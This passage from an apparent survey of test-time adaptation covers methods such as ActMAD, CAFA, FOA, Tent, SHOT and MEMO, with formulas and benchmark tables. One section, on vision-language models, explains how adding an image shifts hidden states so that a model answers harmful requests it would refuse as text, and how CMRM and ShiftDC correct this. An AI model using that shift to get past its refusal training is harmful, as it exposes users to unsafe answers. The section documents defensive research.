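ActMAD, the method that raised the foggy-weather detector's score from 19.6 to 47.7, ignores correlations and describes individual activations in more detail. A convolutional layer produces $C$ channels, each of which is a grid of $W \times H$ values. Batch normalization keeps one mean and one variance per channel, while ActMAD keeps a mean and a variance for every position in every channel, in several layers. For a layer with 256 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, ActMAD stores 100,352 numbers instead of 512.

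Mirza and colleagues model each position separately because the same channel behaves differently in different parts of a picture. In driving scenes, the lower part mostly shows the road and other vehicles, and the upper part shows trees, buildings and sky. Suppose a channel averages 0 in the upper half and 4 in the lower half of clear images, and fog changes both averages to 2. The mean over the whole channel is 2 before and after the change. The channel's variance falls, but that does not show how each half changed. With a separate mean for each position, the method can lower the activations in the upper half and raise them in the lower half.

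For each batch $\mathcal{B}$, ActMAD computes the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of every activation in layer $l$ and compares them with the stored source values $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$:

$$L(\mathcal{B};\theta) = \sum_{l}\Big(\big|\mu_l(\mathcal{B};\theta)-\hat\mu_l\big| + \big|\sigma_l^2(\mathcal{B};\theta)-\hat\sigma_l^2\big|\Big)$$

The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over all channels and positions. The method then takes one gradient step on all the network's weights. In convolutional networks, Mirza and colleagues found it best to compare activations after each normalization and before the nonlinearity that follows, in layers spread evenly through the network. The stored values can come from unlabelled images, as long as those images have not shifted.

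Modelling each position separately makes the estimated means noisier, because each is computed from only as many values as there are images in the batch. With 30 images, the standard error of a mean is about 18% of the activation's standard deviation, even if nothing has shifted. Mirza and colleagues therefore avoided higher moments, such as skewness, which need more data. Accuracy declines gradually as batches get smaller. On ImageNet-C at the worst severity, the error of ResNet-18 was 86.2% without adaptation, 66.0% with batches of 125, 70.5% with batches of 50 and 72.8% with batches of 10.

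The table shows the results of replacing one part of the method at a time. The CIFAR-10-C column gives error (lower is better), and the fog column gives mean average precision (higher is better).

| Version | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | KITTI in fog |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.3 | 19.6 |
| Full ActMAD | 10.4 | 47.7 |
| Last layer only | 12.3 | 36.0 |
| One mean and variance per channel | 11.5 | 38.6 |
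| Higher moments instead of mean and variance | 10.5 | 41.2 |
| Updates to scale and shift only | 10.6 | 45.2 |

Matching several layers matters most, followed by matching positions separately. On CIFAR-10-C, matching only the last layer gave about the same error as the 12.1% from recomputing the normalization statistics. Position matters more for street scenes, which have a regular layout, than for the varied small pictures of CIFAR-10. Updating all the weights helps little more than updating only the scales and shifts. Mirza and colleagues still preferred to update all the weights because they saw no drift and some networks have no scales and shifts to update.

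ActMAD's advantage on classification benchmarks is small. On CIFAR-100-C, the error at the worst severity was 46.7% without adaptation, 36.5% with recomputed statistics, 35.3% with Tent and 34.6% with ActMAD. On ImageNet-C with ResNet-18, the error was 67.2% with Tent and 66.0% with ActMAD, but 64.9% with EATA, a version of entropy minimization that selects which images to learn from. Mirza and colleagues lowered the error to 62.7% by combining EATA with ActMAD, so the two training signals seem to carry different information. ActMAD also works without batch normalization. It cut the error of a group-normalized ResNet-50 from 79.8% to 58.1%, and that of a vision transformer from 49.0% to 36.9%.

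The gains are much larger in object detection, where entropy-based methods don't apply directly. In fog, ActMAD scored 47.7, compared with 32.3 for recomputed statistics. The reported 15.4% improvement is the difference in points, and the relative gain is 48%. In snow, ActMAD raised the score from 24.8 to 64.5, while the best competing method reached 47.5 and required retraining the detector with an extra task. The fog and snow were simulated, so the results don't show how well ActMAD would work in real fog.

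Adaptation and detection together took about 75 seconds for 3,741 street images on a desktop graphics card, or roughly 50 images per second. On CIFAR-10-C, ActMAD took 5.8 seconds, compared with 5.2 for Tent and 2.1 for a method that only adjusts normalization statistics.

### Matching by class

The statistics that ActMAD and CORAL match contain no class information. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed in *CAFA* why this can be a problem. When they matched the overall mean and covariance of a network's final features to the source values, images moved closer to their own class but also to the other classes, so the classes became harder to separate. Domain adaptation methods avoid this because they keep training on labelled source data, which keeps the classes apart.

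CAFA stores a mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma_c$ for every class $c$, and so treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of features. It measures the distance from the features $g(x)$ of an image to a class by the (squared) Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation for less in directions where the class itself varies a lot:

$$D(x;\mu_c,\Sigma_c) = (g(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(g(x)-\mu_c)$$

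The loss compares the distance to the predicted class $\hat y$ with the sum of the distances to all classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAFA}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{D(x_n;\mu_{\hat y_n},\Sigma_{\hat y_n})}{\sum_{c} D(x_n;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)}$$

If an image has a distance of 4 to its predicted class and distances of 12 and 24 to two others, the loss is log(4/40), or −2.30. Halving all three distances leaves the loss unchanged, so it cannot be lowered by shrinking every distance by the same factor. Halving only the distance to the predicted class lowers the loss to log(2/38), or −2.94.

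The table gives error rates (%) for ResNet-50. Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. Its column gives the average over transfers between styles.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1 | 82.0 | 53.8 |
| Recomputed statistics | 15.6 | 68.5 | 52.7 |
| Overall mean and covariance | 19.1 | 72.4 | 55.4 |
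| Distance to predicted class only | 13.0 | 59.1 | 49.5 |
| CAFA | 12.1 | 55.2 | 48.3 |

Matching the overall mean and covariance did worse than recomputing the normalization statistics, and on Office-Home it did worse than no adaptation. The last-layer version of ActMAD also gave weak results. Matching that ignores class appears to work better when it covers many layers, probably because the later layers then receive inputs much like those they were trained on and can separate the classes as before.

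CAFA uses the model's initial prediction to choose which class to move each image towards, so when that prediction is wrong, the loss pulls the image further into the wrong class. It also needs labelled source images before release, though 5% of the training set was enough in these experiments. Storing a separate covariance matrix for each class can take a lot of memory. ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, so the matrices for 1,000 classes would take about 17 GB in 32-bit numbers. One matrix shared by all classes would take 17 MB, and Jung and colleagues found that sharing raised the error on ImageNet-C only from 55.2% to 56.0%.

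### Streams with an uneven mix of classes

A live camera may film mostly one kind of object for several minutes. Such a stream is non-i.i.d. (its images are not independent draws from one fixed distribution), so statistics recomputed on its batches are misleading.

Wang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams*, address this by keeping the reference fixed. Their method, DA-TTA, computes the mean $m_j$ and variance $d_j^2$ of each channel $j$ over the positions within an image. The developer stores the averages of these values over the source data, and the method minimizes

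$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DA}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\Big(\big|m_j^{T}-\bar m_j^{S}\big| + \big|d_j^{2\,T}-\bar d_j^{2\,S}\big|\Big)$$

where $T$ stands for target and $S$ for source. The loss resembles that of ActMAD, but it averages over positions and not separately at each one. Gradient steps change only the scale and shift after each batch normalization. The normalization statistics themselves change once, when the method blends the stored values with those of the first batch. After that, a batch full of dogs cannot replace the statistics that the network will use on the next batch. DA-TTA also minimizes entropy on images that the model classifies with high confidence.

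The table shows error rates (%) on streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together.

| Test set | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Best earlier method | DA-TTA without entropy | DA-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.5 | 75.7 | 27.6 | 28.1 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.5 | 55.3 | 39.3 | 35.8 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 95.8 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 64.8 |

On these streams, recomputing the statistics on each batch is much worse than leaving the model frozen. Alignment alone accounts for most of DA-TTA's gain over the frozen model, although on CIFAR-10-C DA-TTA needs the entropy term to beat the best earlier method. Entropy minimization alone fails on these streams; Tent, for example, has an error of 96.7% on ImageNet-C. Aligning to stored training statistics therefore seems to make entropy minimization safer.

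A batch that contains only dogs should have different statistics from a mixture of all classes, so the source averages are the wrong target for it. The errors probably do limited damage, because successive batches move the model in different directions around the same reference, and because changing scales and shifts can distort the features only to a limited extent.

Other alignment methods also tolerate uneven streams to some degree. Jung and colleagues tested their method, CAFA, on an extreme case of CIFAR-10-C in which each batch came from a single class. They blended source and target normalization statistics to keep the layers stable. The error was 17.6% for CAFA, 26.0% for Tent and 29.1% for the frozen network. Mirza and colleagues simulated a parked car by repeatedly giving ActMAD the same batch of rainy images. The detector's precision fell slightly during each stop and recovered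 when new scenes arrived. They suggest adapting only when a batch is varied enough.

### Searching for a prompt without gradients

All the methods from ActMAD to DA-TTA need backpropagation to compute gradients, and many phones and embedded chips lack the memory for it. Some chips also have fixed weights, and quantized networks, which store weights as integers of 8 bits or fewer, don't provide usable gradients.

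Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, introduced FOA for such devices. It leaves a vision transformer's weights frozen and adds a prompt of three extra vectors to the input. With 768 numbers per vector, there are 2,304 values to choose. FOA searches for them with an evolution strategy called CMA, in the following steps:

1. Draw 28 candidate prompts from a normal distribution.
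2. Run the current batch through the network once with each candidate.
3. Score each candidate by the entropy of the predictions plus a penalty for mismatched activation statistics.
4. Use the predictions from the best candidate as the output for this batch.
5. Move the normal distribution towards the candidates with the best scores, and reshape it to favour the directions in which they lie.

The penalty compares the mean and standard deviation of the classification token in every layer with stored source values. This token is an extra vector that collects information from the whole image, and its final value is the input to the task head. For ImageNet, 32 unlabelled source images were enough to estimate the stored values. PromptAlign also tunes a prompt to match statistics, but it uses gradients to do so.

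After the last layer, FOA also shifts the activations directly. It adds the difference between the source mean $\mu^S$ and a running target mean $\mu(t)$ to the final token $e$:

$$e \leftarrow e + \big(\mu^S-\mu(t)\big), \qquad \mu(t) = 0.1\,\mu(\mathcal{X}_t) + 0.9\,\mu(t-1)$$

where $\mu(\mathcal{X}_t)$ is the mean over the current batch. This takes one subtraction and one addition per image.

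The table gives results for ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Accuracy is the average over 15 corruptions, and time is how long the method takes to process 50,000 images on one graphics card. $K$ is the number of candidate prompts.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Time (s) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5 | 119 | 819 |
| Tent | 59.6 | 259 | 5,165 |
| Activation shift alone | 59.1 | 120 | 821 |
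| FOA, $K=2$ | 59.6 | 255 | 830 |
| FOA, $K=6$ | 62.7 | 740 | 830 |
| FOA, $K=28$ | 66.3 | 3,386 | 832 |

FOA needs almost no extra memory, but its most accurate version takes 28 times as long as plain prediction. Using only the activation shift gives a third of the full accuracy gain with almost no extra computation. But it raises the expected calibration error from 10.5% to 12.7%, while full FOA lowers it to 3.2%. With an 8-bit network, FOA reached 63.5% accuracy using an estimated 208 MB of memory.

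Without the statistics penalty, searching for a prompt by entropy alone lowered accuracy to 44.9%, well below the frozen model, because the search found prompts that made the predictions confident but wrong. With the penalty alone, the search reached 63.4%. When Niu and colleagues used FOA's loss with ordinary gradient updates to the normalization layers, accuracy reached 70.5%, higher than with FOA. Accuracy is therefore not a reason to choose the prompt search if the operator can run backpropagation.

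FOA also works less well on convolutional networks, where a prompt cannot easily influence every position. On Gaussian noise, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3.0% to 22.6%, while Tent reached 29.4%. *EVA-0* (2026) adds that CMA suits only small prompts, because estimating a covariance for many parameters takes a lot of computation. It proposes a search that uses two forward passes per image.

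### Correcting activations layer by layer

*Architecture-Agnostic Test-Time Adaptation via Backprop-Free Embedding Alignment* (Ma, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also uses whitening and recolouring, but applies them throughout the network. The method, PEA, works on both convolutional networks and transformers. The developer stores the mean and covariance of the activations after every block. For ViT-Base this takes about 30 MB, the size of 12 matrices of 768 × 768 numbers.

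PEA runs each batch through the network twice. In the first pass, it measures how far the mean and variance of each block $l$ have moved from the source values and calls this distance $d_l$. It then rescales the distances to weights between 0 and 1:

$$w_l = \frac{d_l-\min_l d_l}{\max_l d_l-\min_l d_l}$$

In the second pass, it whitens and recolours the activations $F_l$ of each block with the CORAL formula to get $Y_l$, and blends the two:

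$$F_l' = (1-w_l)\,F_l + w_l\,Y_l$$

If three blocks have distances of 2, 5 and 12, their weights are 0, 0.3 and 1. The weights are relative, so the block with the largest distance always gets the full correction, even on clean data. This does little harm if the target statistics are accurate, because the correction is then close to zero. The statistics may be inaccurate when batches are small, so PEA uses running averages over past batches and adds slightly altered copies of the images. It also monitors entropy for sudden jumps, which suggest that a new kind of shift has begun.

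Ma and colleagues report that PEA's accuracy is competitive with or better than that of earlier methods on the CIFAR and ImageNet corruption benchmarks. They also ran it on small devices. PEA's two passes should take roughly twice as long as plain prediction, plus the time for the matrix calculations, whereas full FOA needs 28 passes.

The covariance correction is motivated by plots in which corruption appears to shift, stretch and rotate the clouds of features. These plots use t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts distances and angles, so they are weak evidence of rotation. You, Lu and Huang (2025) provide better evidence in *Test-time Correlation Alignment*. They measured covariances directly on CIFAR-10-C and found that these moved further from the source values as the corruption grew more severe.

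### Alignment without stored statistics

Source-free methods have no stored statistics to match. LinearTCA, by You and colleagues, instead uses statistics from the target images that the model classifies most confidently. It measures uncertainty as the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a prediction that gives all probability to the most likely class. For two classes, a 90/10 prediction scores 0.02 and a 60/40 prediction scores 0.32. The images with the lowest scores form a pseudo-source set. LinearTCA then finds a linear transformation that gives all target features the mean and covariance of this set's features, and passes the transformed features to the unchanged head.

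On CIFAR-10-C with ViT-Base, LinearTCA added less than 0.1 seconds to a run of about 4 seconds and did not raise peak memory. Averaged over three networks, it raised accuracy from 57.7% to 66.2% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 24.2% to 25.6% on ImageNet-C. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, it reached 60.3%, compared with 72.2% for recomputing the normalization statistics. It did better with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, raising accuracy on Office-Home from 80.3% to 83.8%.

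The confident images were a reasonable substitute for source data. When You and colleagues used the real source statistics instead, ResNet-18's accuracy on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, rose only from 83.6% to 84.2%. Adding LinearTCA to a method that updates the network gave 88.8%. The main limitation is therefore probably that LinearTCA changes only the final features, when some of the damage from earlier layers is no longer linear.

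Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, use an even simpler correction. NEO keeps a running mean $\tilde\mu$ of the final features of all target images so far, and subtracts it before the head:

$$\hat y = \theta\big(h(x)-\tilde\mu\big)$$

where $h$ is the feature extractor and $\theta$ the head. This is FOA's activation shift with a source mean of zero. The justification comes from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, when the features of each class gather tightly around a class mean and these means spread out symmetrically. With balanced classes and the usual loss and regularization, the average of all features is then zero, so there is nothing to store.

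Ordinary trained networks follow this pattern only approximately, but the approximation was good in the case Murphy and colleagues measured. On images with severe Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between the features of a corrupted image and those of its clean version was −0.44. Subtracting the true difference between the two overall means raised it to 0.51, and subtracting the target mean alone raised it to 0.49. Correcting each class separately as well, which would require labels, raised it only to 0.64, so much of the shift is common to all classes.

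With ViT-Base, NEO raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2% after a single batch of 64 images, about the same as FOA's activation shift. On two small computers, a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson Orin Nano, it used 63% less time and 9% less memory than the methods it was compared with. When each method adapted on 512 images per corruption, NEO beat seven other methods on ImageNet-C, including FOA. This suggests that searching for a good prompt takes more data.

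NEO can estimate the shift from images of one class and improve accuracy on the other 999. The improvement may not extend to the class it has seen, because subtracting that class's mean also removes some of what distinguishes it. In the extreme case, where a stream begins with a single image, NEO subtracts the image's features from themselves, so the first prediction depends only on the head's biases.

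### Restoring refusals in vision-language models

Researchers in AI safety have applied the same idea to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Developers usually build these models on a language model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Adding an image can move the model's hidden states away from the region where that training took effect, so the model may answer a request that it would refuse as plain text. Two methods estimate this shift and subtract it during use. They measure the shift against the model's own behaviour on text, so they need no statistics from the original training data.

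*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced CMRM. Without CMRM, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, gave unsafe answers 61.53% of the time on VLSafe, a set of harmful requests with images. CMRM lowered this to 5.41% by subtracting one shift estimated from a whole dataset, and to 3.15% by estimating a separate shift for each request, which took far more computation. Both figures are close to the rate for text alone. In some tests CMRM did better than fine-tuning on a purpose-built safety dataset, and it caused little loss of general ability.

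ShiftDC, from *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), removes only the part of an image's shift to the hidden state that affects whether the model perceives a request as safe. If an image moves a hidden state by (3, 4) and only the first coordinate separates safe from unsafe requests, the method subtracts (3, 0) and keeps the rest of the visual information. After this correction, models distinguished safe from unsafe requests about as accurately with images as without them.

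The narrower correction preserved LLaVA's other abilities. LLaVA scored 30.5 on MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning, before the correction and 30.4 after it, while two competing defences lowered the score to 25.4 and 27.2. This rules out broad damage to the model, but it is weak evidence that the model still answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which an overcorrected model might refuse.

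## Updating the model from its own predictions

Feature alignment needs a reference to match. A developer who releases only a model provides no source statistics, and the substitutes in LinearTCA and NEO correct only the final features. Gradient descent can correct earlier layers too, but it needs a loss to minimize. The training loss compares predictions with correct labels, which an operator does not have when using the model.

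The replacement must be a loss that depends only on the inputs and the model. It can come from an auxiliary task that creates its own labels, such as rotation prediction. It can also be computed from the model's predictions, using their confidence or their agreement on altered copies of an image. For a language model, the user's question already contains labels, since each word is the correct prediction given the words before it. Niu and colleagues also list feedback from tools, environments and users, but this is not available to an operator who has only unlabelled data.

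### Test-time training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used rotation as the auxiliary task. Their network has the shape of a Y. The lower layers compute features that two branches share. The main branch names the object, and the other decides whether somebody has turned the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The developer trains everything together on source images by minimizing the sum of the two losses:

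$$l_m(x,y;\theta_m,\theta_e) + l_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

Here $l_m$ is the main loss, $l_s$ is the rotation loss, $\theta_e$ are the weights of the shared layers, and $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$ are the weights of the branches. Only the main loss uses the label $y$.

For each test image, the system makes randomly cropped and flipped copies, rotates them, and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss to update the shared layers. The main branch then classifies the image from the updated features. This is the episodic version. An online version takes one step per image without resetting the layers between images.

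On CIFAR-10-C at the worst severity, the online version averaged 20.4% error over the 15 corruptions, compared with 22.6% for a domain adaptation method that had trained on the whole unlabelled test set in advance. Sun and colleagues suggest that domain adaptation has to find features that work for both source and target images, whereas their network can drop features that are useful only for source images.

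Some of the benefit comes from the extra task during the original training. On video frames, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs was 62.7% accurate, and adding the rotation task to its training raised this to 63.5%. Updating the network during use then added 0.3 points in the episodic version and 0.8 in the online version. The episodic version is also slow because each step needs a forward and a backward pass for every copy of the image, so ten steps on 32 copies would take 640 times as long as plain prediction. A single larger step worked almost as well in preliminary tests.

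### When a step on one task helps another

Learning to recognize rotations does not obviously improve the recognition of dogs. Sun and colleagues derived a condition under which it does. Write $g_m$ and $g_s$ for the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses with respect to the shared weights. If the main loss is smooth, so that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, then a step of size $\eta$ on the auxiliary loss gives

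$$l_m(\theta_e-\eta g_s) \;\le\; l_m(\theta_e) - \eta\, g_m^\top g_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\eta^2\|g_s\|^2$$

The middle term lowers the main loss if the inner product $g_m^\top g_s$ is positive, meaning the two gradients are less than 90° apart. The last term grows with the square of the step, so the step must be small. Suppose $g_m = (3, 1)$, $g_s = (1, -2)$ and $\beta = 1$. The inner product is 1, and a step of 0.1 lowers the main loss by at least 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075. A step of 0.5 is not guaranteed to lower it. If $g_s$ were $(-1, 2)$, any sufficiently small step would raise the main loss.

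The theorem assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have, so Sun and colleagues also measured the gradients in their trained network. Over 75 test sets, one for each combination of corruption and severity, the average inner product correlated with the improvement in error at 0.93 for the episodic version and 0.89 for the online one. The condition therefore explains the results well, but an operator cannot check it because computing $g_m$ requires the missing labels.

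Video frames of airplanes show how the auxiliary task can fail. With the CIFAR-10 network, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Most of the airplane images had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation. Others showed an airplane in an open sky, where even a person often could not tell which way was up. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) points to a similar shortcut in outdoor scenes, where the horizon alone reveals the angle. It replaces rotation prediction with the harder task of reconstructing an image with 75% of its patches hidden. The loss on object recognition was still falling after 500 gradient steps on a test image.

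### Tent, step by step

Test-time training works only if the developer adds the auxiliary branch before release. Tent needs no such preparation, because its loss is the entropy of the ordinary predictions. For a network with batch normalization, it works as follows:

1. Discard the stored normalization statistics, and freeze every weight except the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of each normalization layer.
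2. Run a batch through the network, normalizing each layer with the mean and variance of that batch.
3. Output the predictions.
4. Compute the average entropy of the predictions and take one gradient step on all the scales and shifts.
5. Keep the new values for the next batch.

The gradient step comes after the prediction, so it helps only later batches. An operator can run the current batch again with the updated model, but this requires a second forward pass.

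A classifier with two classes shows what the gradient does. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the probability of the first class, where $z$ is the logit, the network's raw score. The slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.70$ the logit is 0.85 and the slope is −0.18. A step of size 1 raises the logit to 1.03 and the probability to 0.74. The formula does not use the correct label, so the step is the same whether or not the prediction was right. If it was right, the usual training loss, $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct class, falls from 0.36 to 0.31. If it was wrong, the loss rises from 1.20 to 1.33. Steps like this lower the average loss only if the model is right on more than about 72% of the images to which it gives a probability of 70%, which means it has to be somewhat underconfident.

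If entropy minimization adjusted each image's logit separately, it would push the logit away from zero and never change the predicted class. Accuracy can improve only because images share parameters. Suppose the method can adjust only one number, which it adds to every logit, and a batch has three images with logits of 1.5, 0.8 and −0.1. The average slope of the entropy is −0.12, so a unit step adds 0.12 to each logit and moves the third image into the first class. This corrects a mistake if fog had lowered all three logits, but creates one if the third image really belonged to the second class. Further steps keep raising all three logits, which is how entropy minimization can collapse into predicting the same class for every image. Later methods such as EATA, SAR and DeYO select which images to learn from, largely to prevent this collapse over long streams.

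With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, Tent's online error averaged 44.0% across all severities, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. Updating on the test images before predicting lowered the error to 42.3%. The best earlier result from a single robust training method was 50.2%, from a network trained on adversarially chosen noise. Wang and colleagues used one gradient per image and did not change the original training.

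The results depend a good deal on which parameters are updated. When Wang and colleagues updated all the weights, the network never did better than without adaptation. Updating only the last layer helped at first and then made the results worse. However, on VisDA-C, where a network trained on rendered 3D models has to recognize objects in real images, updating the scales and shifts reduced the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, and updating everything except the classifier reduced it to 39.6%. A larger shift in the data may therefore require updating more of the network.

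Tent affects the features differently from alignment. Wang and colleagues compared the features of noisy images with those of clean images and with those of a network adapted using the correct labels. Recomputing the statistics moved the features closer to the clean ones, while Tent moved them away from the clean ones but closer to those of the network adapted with labels. Tent did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-V2 or on CIFAR-10.1, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test set.

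### Pseudo-labels and SHOT

A pseudo-label treats the most likely class as certain. In the two-class example, this gives a slope of $p - 1 = -0.30$ at a probability of 0.70. A unit step then raises the probability to 0.76, which is more than with entropy. As a precaution, it is common to use only predictions above a confidence threshold. On CIFAR-100-C at the worst severity, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 41.2% with thresholded pseudo-labels, 37.3% with Tent and 42.6% with recomputed statistics alone.

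The survey by Liang and colleagues describes several refinements. DLTTA averages the predictions of similar images in a memory bank and uses the result as a soft label, so that one odd prediction has less influence. SLR+IT changes the loss so that its gradient does not vanish for highly confident predictions. The gradient of entropy is only −0.05 at a probability of 0.99, so the images the model is most likely to predict correctly contribute little.

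None of these losses rules out collapse. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, added a term that discourages it. Their method, SHOT, keeps the classifier frozen and updates the feature extractor until the target features suit it. Its information-maximization loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) \;-\; H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

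where $p_i$ is the list of predicted class probabilities for image $i$. The first term is Tent's entropy. The second rewards a spread of classes over the batch as a whole. An extended version of the work, *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020), describes the desired outputs as "individually certain and globally diverse".

If a model predicts 90/10 for one image and 10/90 for another, each prediction has an entropy of 0.33 and their average, 50/50, has an entropy of 0.69, so the loss is −0.37. If the model collapses and predicts 99/1 for both, the individual entropies fall to 0.06, so a loss based on them alone would be lower for the collapsed model. But the entropy of the average also falls to 0.06, which raises the loss to 0, its highest possible value.

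The diversity term assumes that the classes are mixed. It pushes some correct predictions towards other classes when the stream is uneven, as it is from a live camera.

SHOT also uses pseudo-labels, but doesn't take them directly from the model's predictions. It computes an average feature vector for each class from the target images, weighting each image by its predicted probability of belonging to that class, and then assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. Wang and colleagues note that SHOT can reach a lower error than Tent, but it makes several passes over the whole target set and needs more tuning. It therefore suits an operator who can collect data before making predictions.

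### Agreement between altered copies

Tent needs a batch. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, adapt to a single image by making randomly altered copies of it. The copies all show the same object, so the model should give them the same label. MEMO averages the predictions over $B$ copies $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_B$ and minimizes the entropy of the average:

$$\ell(\theta;x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x_b)\right)$$

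If the model predicts 90/10 on one copy and 10/90 on another, the average is 50/50 and the loss is high, even though each prediction is confident. The loss is low only when the predictions are confident and agree. SHOT's diversity term instead pushes the average prediction over different images toward an even spread across classes, because different images should have different labels.

MEMO takes one gradient step on all the weights, classifies the original image, and resets the model. It also blends the image's normalization statistics with the stored ones, which get a weight of 16/17. The table shows results for ResNet-50 and for RVT, a vision transformer designed for robustness. The ImageNet-C columns give mCE and the others give error (%).

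| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | RVT, ImageNet-C | RVT, ImageNet-R | RVT, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 | 63.9 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Average over copies, no update | 77.9 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Blended statistics, one image | 71.4 | 61.1 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| MEMO, one image | 69.9 | 58.8 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Recomputed statistics, 256 images | 61.6 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 51.0 | 78.3 |
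| Tent, online | 54.4 | 57.7 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, most of MEMO's gain comes from the blended statistics, and Tent does far better because it learns about the corruption from thousands of images. For RVT, most of the gain comes from the gradient step, and MEMO does better than Tent on all three sets. On ImageNet-A, which has no common corruption to learn, Tent makes RVT worse and MEMO improves it, though simply averaging the predictions over the copies improves it slightly more.

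Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts of the loss separately on CIFAR-10-C. The error was 22.5% without adaptation, 21.5% with episodic test-time training using rotation, and 19.6% with MEMO. Using either confidence or agreement alone gave 20.0%, so the two signals overlap heavily. With 64 copies, MEMO took about one second per image, most of it spent creating the copies. With four copies, it took a tenth of a second and still gave a significant gain on ImageNet-R.

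When Zhang and colleagues carried the updates forward instead of resetting the model, it tended to predict the same class with full confidence for every image. Resetting therefore seems to make it safe to update all the weights. Test-time prompt tuning later used a similar loss to update a prompt and left the weights frozen.

### Deriving the loss from the original training

Entropy is one of many functions that reward confident predictions, and nothing so far explains why it should be the right one. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) searched for a better one by using a small neural network as the loss. They trained this network on labeled data from four extra corruptions, so that minimizing its output would improve a CIFAR-10 classifier as much as possible. On the 15 standard corruptions, the classifier's error was 12.35% with the learned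 loss and 13.14% with Tent.

The learned loss was almost exactly entropy, apart from a constant factor and a temperature, a number that divides all the logits first. When Goyal and colleagues replaced it with entropy scaled in this way, the error was 12.32%. The learned loss had the same form for different architectures. For a classifier trained with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy, however, the search found a negative square, which gave an error of 13.48%, compared with 14.57% for entropy.

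Their explanation starts from the form that many training losses share:

$$L(h,y) = f(h) - y^\top h$$

where $h$ is the list of logits, $y$ is the correct label as a list of zeros with a single one, and $f$ depends on the loss. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $h$ is zero, so $\nabla f(h) = y$. A well-trained model comes close to this on its training data, which means that $\nabla f(h)$ can stand in for the label. Goyal and colleagues call it the conjugate pseudo-label. Substituting it gives a loss without labels:

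$$L_{\mathrm{conj}}(h) = f(h) - \nabla f(h)^\top h$$

For cross-entropy, $f(h) = \log\sum_i e^{h_i}$ and its gradient is the list of predicted probabilities. The formula then reduces to the entropy of those probabilities, which is Tent's loss. For squared error, $f(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h\|^2$ and the formula gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|h\|^2$, the negative square that the search had found.

When the method computes the gradient, it has to let the pseudo-label change along with the model. If it held the label fixed at 70/30 for a prediction of 70/30, the cross-entropy would already be at its minimum, so its slope would be zero rather than −0.18.

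The recipe is most useful for less common losses. PolyLoss, for example, is cross-entropy plus $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the model gives to wrong classes. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the conjugate pseudo-label for a prediction of 70/30 is 64/36, so using the prediction itself as the label would overstate the confidence that this training loss implies. Goyal and colleagues report that the conjugate loss consistently beat the alternatives, including entropy for classifiers trained with PolyLoss. However, choosing the temperature well requires labelled validation data, and the derivation holds only near the optimum, so it offers no guarantee when a large shift moves the model far from that optimum.

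### Language models

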